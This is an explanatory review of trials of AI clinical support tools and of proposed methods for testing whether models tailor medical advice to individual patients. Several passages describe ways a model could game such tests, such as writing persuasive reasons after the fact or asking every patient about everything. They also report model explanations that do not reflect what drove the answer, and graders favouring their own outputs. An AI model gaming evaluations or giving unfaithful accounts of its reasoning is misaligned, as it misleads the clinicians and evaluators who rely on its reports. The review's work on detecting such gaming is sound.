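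A tool can improve treatment plans while barely changing the rate of treatment failure. Suppose it prevents a treatment error in one visit out of 14, as the earlier study found, and that one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure. The tool would then prevent between three and four failures per 1,000 patients, a difference this trial would probably have missed. In the pooled trials of older prompts, care also improved much more than patients' health did.

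Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, made this point in the University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Much of primary care deals with common illnesses that clear up by themselves, so better clinical reasoning may hardly change the results.

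The mix of patients matters as much as their number when evaluating individualized judgment. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients were over 55, so hardly any can have resembled Boyd's hypothetical woman with five diseases. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes.

### How officers responded to alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly safe and appropriate in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. They were neutral about the rest. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%.

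The panel judged the officer's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. This figure covers all 1,000 decisions, including those to follow the AI's advice, so it does not show how often officers were right to reject it. The panel judged 716 decisions unjustified, but officers rejected the advice only 232 times. Even if every rejection was unjustified, the panel also faulted at least 484 of the 768 decisions to follow the advice fully or partly. In many of these, the officer presumably acted on only part of a good recommendation.

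The figure therefore can't be compared with those from older American studies of drug alerts, in which reviewers judged only the overrides. It also depends on what officers wrote down. An officer who skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it may have been right, but would look careless to a reviewer if the reason wasn't in the notes.

Clinicians are supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but officers don't seem to be good at rejecting bad advice either. In the review of records from 2024, they seem to have caught fewer than half of the harmful recommendations, and 67 ended up in the final notes. Officers changed nothing in 62% of encounters.

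Some evidence suggests that officers learned from the alerts. Korom and colleagues report that the share of visits in which the AI group's first notes triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during their study. The officers may have become better clinicians, or just better at writing notes that avoid alerts. For example, a note with missing vital signs triggers a red alert, so an officer could avoid some alerts by recording vital signs every time.

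### The Nigerian study

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found a way to check written plans against the patient without waiting for rare failures. They worked at two clinics in Kano with 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often stand in for doctors in rural Nigeria. Each of 660 patients went through the same steps:

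1. A health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately, wrote a plan and treated the patient.
4. Patients with relevant symptoms had tests for malaria, anaemia or urinary infection, if they agreed and the physician had not already ordered them.
5. The physician rated the worker's two plans without being told which was which.

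The clinics never carried out the workers' plans, so the study can't show whether patients recovered faster. But it compares two plans for the same patient, which avoids unbalanced groups. One of the judges had also examined that patient.

In response to the model's advice, the workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%, and they said the model helped them give better care in 95% of cases. The physicians found an error in about 64% of the original plans, and the model lowered that rate by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The revised plans left out a needed drug 2.5 percentage points less often but included more tests of no clinical use.

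Three academic physicians from Kano also reviewed plans for 59 of the patients. The reviewers had the workers' notes, the clinic physician's notes and the test results, but had never met the patients. Two of them rated each case. The table shows how AI changed the ratings, in percentage points.

| Rating | Academic reviewers, 59 patients | Clinic physicians, same 59 | Clinic physicians, about 450 |
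|---|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Plan risks short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 | −1.8 |
| Plan risks lasting harm | −8.4 | −6.5 | −0.9 |
| Plan is the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 | +2.8 |

All the academic reviewers' results were statistically significant, and none of the clinic physicians' were. The two groups disagreed most clearly in the last row, where the academic reviewers strongly favoured the AI-assisted plans and the clinic physicians, if anything, preferred the originals. Chance could explain the difference between the two groups' results on the risk of harm.

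### Why the reviewers disagreed

The interpretation most favourable to individualized judgment is that the clinic physicians knew something about the patients that was not in the notes. Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases and found that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seemed to account for most of the disagreement. One example of the model's feedback concerns a woman with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model advised rechecking the pressure and, if it stayed high, starting or adjusting blood pressure drugs before giving her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise it further.

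The academic reviewers gave plans more credit for advice of this kind, but they may have been rewarding a textbook answer. The clinic physicians may have thought that treating her blood pressure wouldn't help the problem she came with, that it wasn't a priority for her, or that she wouldn't keep taking the drugs.

But the academic reviewers had more training, and they may have been right. Untreated high blood pressure causes strokes years later, a risk that a doctor dealing with a sore leg can easily undervalue. The clinic physicians may also have been following a local rule. The researchers' instructions to the model listed the clinic's priorities, including addressing high blood pressure only when there were signs of a severe heart condition. A physician who ignored a reading of 163/107 for that reason would be following a guideline rather than tailoring care to the woman.

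Bias against AI is a less convincing explanation, because the physicians rated a plan more favourably when they believed AI had helped with it, and adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. Case selection is also less convincing. The researchers picked the 59 cases because the clinic physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans. This limits how far the result applies to other patients, but it doesn't obviously explain why academic reviewers would prefer the AI-assisted plans and the physicians wouldn't.

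Inconsistent ratings probably explain some of it. The academic reviewers and the clinic physicians agreed about short-term harm only slightly more often than expected by chance. The physicians also judged each plan against their own diagnosis, so they could mark down a worker's plan for being different even if it was no worse. Even a perfect method of combining these ratings would not show which plan was best for the patient.

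### What the laboratory tests found

The laboratory tests provide a check on the plans that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. The table shows the number of tests each plan called for, among patients whose condition the researchers could establish.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, tested under the worker's first plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
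| Tested under the AI-assisted plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients without the condition | 560 | 339 | 400 |
| Of these, tested under the worker's first plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tested under the AI-assisted plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

AI led workers to order fewer malaria tests for people without malaria, which was sensible in the dry season, when the disease is rare. They also ordered more tests for the other two conditions because of it, but almost all the extra tests went to people without those conditions. A negative test isn't necessarily a mistake, and these cost only about 50 cents each. But a tool that identified which patients needed testing should have found more than one extra case of each condition.

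The physicians also missed most cases of anaemia and urinary infection. They ordered far fewer tests than the workers but were no better at finding patients with either condition. Their opinion of a plan is therefore an imperfect standard, even though they had examined the patient.

In the one malaria case where the AI-assisted plans did worse, the model's advice to confirm a positive malaria test before treating was right, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug.

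### Good and bad advice, followed equally

Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the model's recommendations by whether they would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. The model suggested about 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, about 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear.

Workers followed about 37% of the suggested changes that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved them further away. If the physician's plan is a fair standard, the workers hardly distinguished good advice from bad. This matters for any system that relies on a clinician to recognise when standard advice doesn't suit a patient. The workers had been trained to treat the feedback as possibly flawed and knew that their plans would not reach the patient, so they had little reason to accept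 advice they doubted.

The model's advice may have been weak because the workers had missed or failed to record important facts. To test this, the researchers gave the model the physician's description of each patient along with the worker's plan. Its advice on tests then moved somewhat closer to the physician's decisions. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from those decisions, so incomplete notes were only part of the problem.

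These results come from one model with one set of instructions in early 2025, and newer models may do better. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the health workers at these clinics are better trained than average, which might leave less for a model to improve. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries.

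### Practicality and cost

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), evaluators rated how practical and cost-effective treatment plans were, separately from whether they were safe and appropriate. The study tested AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro that interviews patients by text. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each conversation and could step in, but none had to stop one.

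The clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, which neither the clinicians nor the patients saw. Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's record, and three evaluators compared AMIE's plan with the clinician's without knowing which was which.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three did in 75%. The evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the overall quality of their diagnoses, or in whether their plans were safe and appropriate. But they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (*p* = 0.003) and more cost-effective (*p* = 0.004).

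A rubric that covered only diagnosis, safety and appropriateness would not have shown the clinicians' advantage in practicality, the rating in these studies that comes closest to measuring whether a plan suits the patient's life. But the comparison was unequal because the clinicians could examine the patient and had read AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the chat. The clinicians also knew the clinic and what it could easily arrange. This extra information, rather than better use of the same facts, may explain why their plans were more practical.

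The patients were also easier to plan for than many, because the study took only English speakers with a single main complaint who could use a computer, and it excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health problems. It had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether the interview improved anyone's care.

The clinicians' advantage on cost fits the work that Bergamaschi and colleagues cite, in which language models recommended more expensive care than the treating doctors did. In the Kenyan trial, however, one of the AI tool's functions was to flag unnecessary prescriptions, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with AI, while running the model cost about 4 cents. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the 4 cents doesn't include building or maintaining the system. Still, the saving suggests that cost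 depends partly on the setting and on what a tool is designed to do.

### Whether tailoring made the difference

None of these studies can show whether tailoring care to individual patients improves their health, because none varied tailoring separately from everything else the AI did. In the Kenyan trial, the same tool reminded officers to record vital signs, suggested diagnoses, checked prescriptions and summarised guidelines. If patients had clearly done better, any of these could have been the reason. The panel's rating of whether a plan was "appropriate" doesn't isolate tailoring either, since a plan can earn a high rating for matching the guideline or for taking account of a patient's circumstances.

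A trial that shows no clear benefit is just as hard to interpret. Suppose again that a guideline's treatment is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients. An AI tool leads clinicians to give it to 40 typical patients who would otherwise have missed it, but also to 40 of the exceptions. Adherence rises by eight percentage points, but the number of patients who get the right treatment stays the same. If the treatment harms the exceptions as much as it helps the typical patients, a trial that counts only failures would find no effect, just as it would for a tool that changed nothing.

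The Kenyan and Nigerian tools also could do little to tailor care to patients' lives, because they received only what the clinician had typed. If the clinician didn't ask why a patient had stopped taking a drug, the model didn't have that information. Such a tool could still help by prompting the clinician to ask, and Korom and colleagues found 32% fewer history-taking errors in the AI group. But that figure covers all kinds of missing history, from the length of a fever to a lost job.

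## Proposals for measuring context-sensitive judgment

A test of judgment has to reward justified deviations from a guideline without rewarding deviation in general. To do this, researchers have proposed comparing a model's answers to two versions of a case, having the model interview a simulated patient, grading its reasons, scoring it against a range of expert opinion, and using medical records to estimate how real patients would have fared under its advice. Each method is incomplete, and a developer could game any of them.

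### Building a paired-case test

The paired-case test comes from general research on language models. Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), in *MamaReason*, trace it to "contrast sets", which make small but meaningful changes to test items, and to CheckList, a method that organises tests around the behaviour a model should show. A test writer could build one around the 79-year-old woman with diabetes like this:

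1. Choose a recommendation and list the facts that decide whether it suits a patient. Here the recommendation is to step up treatment, and one such fact is a history of dangerously low blood sugar.
2. Write a base case in which the recommendation is right, such as the woman who is otherwise well.
3. Write a version with a fact that should change the plan. She has fallen twice because of low blood sugar.
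4. Write a version with a fact that should not change it. Her neighbour has fallen twice because of low blood sugar. A model that reacts to the phrase instead of the patient will get this one wrong.
5. Ask several clinicians to choose a plan for each version, without telling them which answer the writer expects, and set aside the cases on which they disagree.
6. Give the model each version in a separate conversation, several times over.

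*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a model to edit exam questions so that a different answer would be correct. Clinicians have to check such edits because a realistic change may not alter the right answer. Changing a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg worked for a question about heparin, a blood thinner dosed by weight. In another question, the model changed a 24-year-old patient from a man to a woman, which was just as realistic but left the answer the same.

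Whether a fact is relevant also depends on the question. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests models that sort emergency patients by urgency. It adds one phrase to a case, such as a note that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter, without changing the symptoms or vital signs. Insurance shouldn't affect how urgently someone needs care, but in Weiner's actor study it did determine which inhaler the man with asthma should get.

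*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedPIC-Bench, the most carefully checked test of this kind. It is built from published rules about risky drugs, using only rules that depend on an explicit fact about the patient, such as age, pregnancy or kidney function. A language model drafted each rule in a standard format, and people checked every field against the source. Scripts then generated the questions, and experts reviewed all of them. The test has 284 ordinary questions and 183 in which a changed fact decides whether the rule applies.

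Some of the changes make a warning apply ("activation") and others remove the reason for it ("deactivation"). For example, changing a patient's age from 78 to 48 would deactivate a warning against using a drug in people over 65. Hou and colleagues also counted how often a model got both members of a linked pair right.

| Model | Activation | Deactivation | Both members of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
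| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 35% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58% | 7% | 3% |

On MedPIC-Bench, most of the 28 models did worse at dropping a warning than at raising one. This is fairly direct evidence of unjustified guideline-following, because a model that keeps a warning after the reason for it has gone is following a rule that no longer applies. The format may exaggerate the gap, because the right answer when a warning no longer applies is often "None of the above", which models tend to avoid in other tests too. Like other tests that take their answers from guidelines, MedPIC-Bench also can't show whether a model would recognise an exception that the rule's writers missed.

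### Scoring the pairs

Suppose a test has 100 edits that should change the answer and 100 that should not. A system that always follows the guideline gets 0 on the first set and 100 on the second, while one that changes its answer after every edit gets 100 and 0. Both systems average 50, the same as tossing a coin.

A better combined score adds the two percentages and subtracts 100, which equals the hit rate minus the false-departure rate. The last column below shows how many of 1,000 patients each system would treat correctly if 100 were exceptions to the guideline.

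| System | Changes when it should | Stays when it should | Average | Combined score | Right for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 0% | 100% | 50 | 0 | 900 |
| Always yields | 100% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Responsive | 80% | 90% | 85 | 70 | 890 |
| Careful | 60% | 95% | 77.5 | 55 | 915 |

The combined score is zero, as it should be, for the three systems that ignore the patient. But it ranks the responsive system above the careful one, even though the careful system would treat more patients correctly and the responsive system would do worse than one that always follows the guideline. The test has equal numbers of exceptions and typical patients, while the clinic has nine typical patients for every exception, so researchers should publish both percentages alongside the combined score.

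Hou et al. and Adewuyi et al. use a stricter rule that gives credit only when a model gets both versions of a case right. A model that always follows the guideline scores zero, as does one that always yields. Adewuyi et al. also report how often a model fails the changed version when it gets the original right. If a model gets both versions right in 60 pairs and only the original right in 20, this rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

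Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, MedGuideX's result of 51 out of 100 on pairs in which the action should change has a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 61%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take nearly 400 pairs. It would take more if many pairs came from the same rule, because a model that misunderstands a rule tends to fail every pair based on it. Hou and colleagues accounted for this kind of overlap by resampling whole groups of related questions when they calculated their intervals.

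Comparing two systems on the same pairs is hard too, because only the pairs on which they differ help show which is better. Adewuyi and colleagues compared two ways of getting answers from a model for maternal and child health, using 217 pairs. One method was right on 27 pairs that the other missed and wrong on 14 that the other got right. Its lead of six percentage points was just statistically significant on one standard test and just short of significance on another.

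The same study found that the model often reasoned for so long that it hit the length limit before giving a final answer, a practical problem that can look like rigid thinking. With those cases counted as wrong, the model got both versions right in 45% of pairs. When the researchers prompted it to finish, the figure rose to 64%. In most of the unfinished cases, the model had already named a diagnosis in its reasoning, and it usually gave the same one when it finished.

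### Patients who reveal a problem only when asked

A pair of written cases includes the decisive fact, so it can't test whether a model would have found it. Weiner's actors, who played patients, gave a hint and explained it only if the doctor asked. Language models can now play the patient, which makes the method much cheaper to repeat.

*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed system of this kind. Each of its 366 simulated patients has an invented medical record, a set of memories and a changing emotional state, which determine what the patient mentions or holds back. The AI doctor knows only the patient's name and the reason for the visit. Nine models held 7,097 conversations with these patients, usually about 13 messages long. Automated judges rated each conversation on up to 105 criteria, from 1 (deficient) to 4 (exemplary).

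Several criteria concern individualized judgment. One is how well the model adapts its advice to the patient's social, cultural and economic circumstances. Another is whether a drug is practical given its cost and the patient's ability to take it as prescribed, and a third is whether the model avoids unnecessary screening tests. For the choice of first treatment, "guideline adherence" and "personalization" are separate criteria.

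Scoring adherence and personalization separately is useful, but averaging the two scores removes the benefit. For the woman who has fallen, a plan that increases treatment might score 4 for adherence and 1 for personalization, while a plan that leaves her treatment unchanged might score 1 and 4. Both plans average 2.5, although one of them could cause a third fall.

MedPI's scores are also hard to trust on matters of judgment. Models played the doctors, the patients and the judges, and the researchers did not establish how well the judges agree with medical experts. All the judges came from the Gemini 2.5 family, which was also one of the families being tested. The judges decided after each conversation how well it had suited the patient, whereas Weiner's team settled beforehand what each actor would reveal and which plan was right.

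Future tests could combine the two methods. A test writer would plant one hint, fix the answer the patient gives if asked, and write a second version in which the same hint is harmless. Someone would also need to read a sample of transcripts, because a language model playing a patient may invent new facts or reveal the answer before being asked. Fajardo and colleagues criticise earlier simulated patients for being too cooperative in this way.

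A model could still game such a test by asking about money, transport, family and mood in every conversation, which would uncover most hidden problems without the model noticing any hints. Limiting the number of questions, or subtracting a little from the score for each one with no basis in the conversation, would discourage this. The problem already occurs in practice, since OpenAI's and xAI's models scored 20% or less in MedPI on managing their questions and pacing the conversation.

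### Changing the clinic as well as the patient

The right plan also depends on where the patient is. *One Patient, Many Contexts*, by Li, Reis, the Harvard researcher Marinka Zitnik and colleagues (2025), calls for benchmarks that vary the medical specialty, region and patient population. The researchers want models to adjust to such changes without retraining, which they call context-switching.

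One of their examples is a patient who comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms and has never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The standard response is to remind the patient to book the appointment, but a reminder will achieve little if the patient lives far from the clinic, has no childcare or cannot take time off work.

Li and colleagues suggest measuring whether referrals succeed, whether patients keep their appointments and how quickly symptoms resolve. These measures would detect a plan that looks sensible but that the patient can't follow. But they also depend on things a model can't control, such as bus routes and waiting lists, and a model could improve its figures by referring only the patients most likely to turn up. To test performance across regions, they propose working with local experts to measure adherence to local guidelines and common practice.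 This would detect a model that gives American advice in Kenya but, like other adherence scores, would be weak when the patient is an exception to the local guideline.

### Grading the reason for a departure

A doctor who leaves the woman's treatment alone because the clinic is running late makes the right choice by accident. Asking for a reason can distinguish that doctor from one who has noticed the falls. Shen and colleagues used an automated judge that gives no credit for a correct action if the explanation leaves out the decisive fact.

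Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, offer a fuller scheme that rates an answer from 1 to 5 in areas such as factual accuracy, the soundness of each step, the handling of uncertainty and safety. An answer that reaches a correct conclusion through bad reasoning should score poorly on reasoning. They penalize repetition and irrelevant material only when it interferes with the answer's clinical purpose, so an answer loses no points for explaining a real risk. Clinicians still have to write down what matters in each case, and nobody has yet tested whether different raters would give similar scores.

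For departures from a guideline, a grader could ask four questions:

- Does the answer name a fact that is actually in the record?
- Does it explain how that fact changes the likely benefit or harm?
- Does the plan follow from the explanation?
- Does the plan avoid tests and treatments that the patient doesn't need?

The answer "Given her age and individual needs, I would not intensify treatment" fails the first two questions because it would fit almost any 79-year-old patient. The answer "Low blood sugar has already made her fall twice, and a stronger dose would make another fall more likely" passes both. It would fail the last question if it also included orders for a brain scan and a week of heart monitoring without reason to suspect a problem.

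The grader should ask for reasons when a model follows the guideline too. Otherwise a model can avoid scrutiny by never departing from it.

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should assess agents' reasoning, the safety of their process and their use of resources as well as their final output. Penalties for needless care fit this broader proposal. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps, such as looking up records, ordering tests and drafting a plan. If one agent reaches the correct diagnosis after a blood test and another reaches it after a blood test, two scans and a biopsy, a score based only on the diagnosis would rate them equally.

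The main weakness of grading reasons is that a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which models often failed to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their output. Hou and colleagues found cases where the explanation mentioned the changed fact about the patient but the answer did not reflect it. A model can also learn to write persuasive reasons for whatever plan it gives. The best check is to remove the fact given as the reason from the case and ask again. If the woman's falls explain the decision to leave her treatment unchanged, the model should give the standard plan once they are removed.

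### Scoring when experts disagree

Excluding every case on which clinicians disagree makes a test easier to defend but also removes many of the cases that need the most judgment. Script concordance tests keep these cases and give partial credit for less popular answers.

The same approach could work for whole plans. Suppose nine of ten doctors would step up treatment for the healthier version of the woman, but only two of the same ten would do so for the version with the two falls, a drop of 70 percentage points. If a model recommends more treatment in nine of ten runs on the first version and eight of ten on the second, its drop is only 10 points. The model has barely responded to a fact that most of the doctors considered decisive, and the test shows this without anyone having to choose a single right answer.

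Researchers should avoid rewarding a model for copying the experts' disagreement. If seven of ten doctors would give a drug and three would not, a model that gives it to seven of every ten identical patients matches the panel's split exactly, but its decisions are inconsistent. Partial credit avoids this problem. Under the usual rule, the more popular answer earns 1 point and the other earns 3/7, so a model that always chooses the popular answer averages 1 point and the inconsistent model averages 0.83.

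Ten doctors are also a small sample. With a 7–3 split, the share of all similar doctors who would give the drug could plausibly be from 40% to 89%, so the "popular" answer might not be the majority view. A larger panel would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most doctors share.

### Learning from what happened to patients

Kaul and Khurshid want to avoid relying on opinion wherever possible. They recommend testing whether models can predict the results of completed randomised experiments. Where no experiment exists, they suggest target trial emulation, in which researchers specify the trial they would like to run and then imitate it as closely as they can with existing medical records. A model that did well on such tests might eventually help to improve guidelines, an ability that cannot be measured by a test that uses guidelines as the answer key.

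Past trials have two drawbacks as test material. Their results may have been in a model's training data, a risk that Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge. And most trials report average effects, so predicting them correctly doesn't show that a model can identify the patients whose response differs from the average. Data on individual participants would help test this, if the trials' owners share them.

Another way to use records is off-policy evaluation, which estimates how patients would have fared under a different way of choosing treatments (a "policy"). Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the basic method. It gives more weight to past patients whose treatment the new policy would probably have chosen, and less to the others. For a single decision, the weight is

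*weight* = (probability that the new policy picks this treatment) ÷ (probability that the doctors picked it)

Suppose the records contain 100 patients like the woman who has fallen. Doctors stepped up treatment for 80 of them and left it unchanged for 20. An AI policy would step up treatment for such patients 10% of the time. The weight is 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 for each patient whose treatment doctors stepped up, and 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 for each of the others.

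| What doctors did | Patients | Did well | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted number who did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped up treatment | 80 | 56 | 0.125 | 10 | 7 |
| Left it alone | 20 | 18 | 4.5 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | | 100 | 88 |

Patients did well in 74% of cases under the doctors' decisions, and the estimate for the AI policy is 88%. The method does not require anyone to decide which plan was right for any patient, and it can favour a policy that departs from the guideline.

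But the estimate depends almost entirely on the 20 patients whose treatment the doctors did not change. If one more of them had done badly, the estimate would drop by 4.5 percentage points. By a standard formula, the 100 weighted patients provide about as much information as 25 ordinary ones. The loss can be far greater in practice. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) analysed a Korean stroke registry in which, by the same sort of calculation, 44,894 patients provided only as much information as about 94.

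Treatments that involve many decisions make this worse, because the weights for each decision multiply. Gottesman and colleagues studied sepsis patients whose doctors adjusted fluids and blood pressure drugs every four hours, making about 13 decisions per patient on average. A policy that always makes a definite choice and agrees with the doctors 80% of the time will match all 13 decisions for only about 5% of patients, and the basic method gives the other patients no weight.

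Guidelines can cause a shortage of useful records. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) points out that doctors who follow guidelines closely leave little variation in treatment to learn from. If every doctor had stepped up treatment in cases like the woman's, the records would contain no evidence of what happens when a doctor doesn't.

### When the reason isn't in the records

The more serious problem is that doctors don't write down all their reasons. Suppose all 20 patients whose treatment doctors left alone lived with a relative who could help them, and none of the other 80 did. Suppose also that stepping up treatment makes no difference, and that 90% of patients with help do well, compared with 70% of those without. These assumptions produce the figures in the table. Under the AI policy, 74% of patients would do well, the same as before, so the estimated improvement to 88%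 would be false.

This is confounding by indication again, and it's especially damaging here because a test of judgment is mostly about facts like having help at home. One response is to report a range instead of a single figure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers can assume a limit on how strongly unrecorded facts affect treatment and outcome, then calculate the best and worst results consistent with that limit. A wide range suggests that the records can't settle the question.

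Algorithms trained on such data can make dangerous recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found that theirs tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because there were almost no untreated patients for comparison, the algorithm rated not treating them more highly.

Rhee's study shows that a false improvement can look convincing. An algorithm for choosing drugs after a stroke seemed to do better than doctors, with a *p*-value of 0.0002, and the result passed a common check for unrecorded confounders. But the measure of success partly reflected patients' disability three months later, which depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. When Rhee removed the part of the outcome predictable from patients' condition on arrival, the advantage shrank by about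 three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

Off-policy evaluation is even harder with language models, because the formula needs the probability of each treatment, which a model writing free text doesn't supply. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) solved this by making a model choose among 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses, so that they could calculate the exact probability of each. Their system, which used a second model to pick among the first one's suggestions, had a better estimated result than the doctors did. But the options didn't include asking why a patient stopped taking her pills or finding her a cheaper drug. Off-policy evaluation therefore suits frequent, narrow decisions in intensive care better than decisions that depend most on a patient's circumstances.

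### Is judgment too subjective to grade?

All of these methods except the last rely on clinicians' opinions at some point, and clinicians disagree. A critic could reasonably conclude that a score for judgment would mostly measure the graders' preferences.

The best recent evidence for this objection comes from Rwanda. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians and five language models rated answers to questions from community health workers. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as understanding of the local context. Pairs of clinicians had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of models agreed more, averaging 0.53, but pairs of one model and one clinician averaged only 0.22.

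The best automated grader, Claude Opus 4.1, gave scores equivalent to the clinicians' on four of the 11 criteria. Combining several models raised this to five. GPT-5 was generally too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. Some of the errors matter directly for judging tailored care:

- All the models except GPT-5 were too forgiving of irrelevant content. They were better at spotting omissions.
- Gemini, Claude and one other model favoured longer answers much more than the clinicians did.
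- The models gave almost every answer a perfect score for freedom from demographic bias, while the clinicians saw bias in some of them.

A rubric that relies on such graders would probably favour the long, exhaustive plans that critics of HealthBench already worry about. These graders are old and were given simple instructions without Rwandan guidelines or worked examples, so better preparation might improve the results. Clinicians were also biased, strongly favouring answers written by other people.

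Other studies have found much better agreement when the task is more specific. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and matched physicians' choices 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. A review, *Artificial Authority*, found that automated graders come close to clinicians when the criteria describe something observable, but are less reliable on subtle categories such as harm and empathy. These findings suggest asking "Does the plan avoid drugs that could lower her blood sugar further?" instead of "How well does the plan suit her?"

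Asking graders specific questions doesn't remove every bias. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 gave its highest scores to replies it had written, and models from Google and Meta also preferred those replies to the clinicians' drafts. Using a grader from a different model family may therefore not be enough to remove this bias.

Reviewers can also agree often by chance. Hou and colleagues' reviewers initially agreed 85% of the time on whether an item was valid. If each reviewer had accepted 90% of the items at random, they would have agreed 82% of the time. Researchers should report a chance-corrected measure such as kappa along with the percentage.

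Averaging several clinicians' ratings makes them more reliable. If 0.32 is roughly one clinician's reliability, the average of six would have a reliability of about 0.74, which is good enough for many comparisons between models. The obstacle is cost, which Williams and colleagues put at $9.17 per response for human evaluation and $0.12 for the most expensive automated grader. If each clinician's rating cost $9.17, having six clinicians rate 200 answers would cost about $11,000, compared with $24 for the automated grader.

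The objection is a good reason not to trust one person's or one model's overall impression of a plan, but not to give up on measuring judgment. Existing benchmarks also depend on opinions, which are easier to overlook because someone settled them before the test began.

### Comparing the methods

The costs in this table are rough rankings, since few researchers publish what their tests cost to build.

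| Method | Cost | What it detects | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired cases | Moderate to build, low to run | Whether advice responds to relevant facts and ignores irrelevant ones | Train the model on the same kinds of edit |
| Simulated patients | Moderate with AI patients, high with actors | Whether a model finds a hidden problem and uses it | Ask every patient about everything |
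| Graded reasons | High with clinicians, low with automated graders | Right choices made for bad reasons, and needless care | Write persuasive reasons after choosing the plan |
| Spread of expert opinion | High, because each case needs a panel | Overreaction and underreaction in uncertain cases | Stick to popular or middling answers |
| Past trial results | Low if the data are public | Whether a model understands what treatments do | Memorise published results |
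| Off-policy evaluation | High, because it needs large, detailed records | Whether a policy might improve patients' outcomes | Try many definitions of success and report the best |

Combining methods makes a test harder to game. A model that asks every patient about everything must still leave the plan unchanged when the answers are harmless, and a model that justifies its plan persuasively will fail if the plan stays the same after testers delete the fact it cited. Paired cases are the most practical place to start, because they are easy to rerun on each new model and measure both kinds of mistake. Test writers could then turn some pairs into conversations with simulated patients and have clinicians grade the reasons given in a sample of answers. They should also keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, since a model trained on the test may learn which kinds of sentence the writers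 tend to insert.
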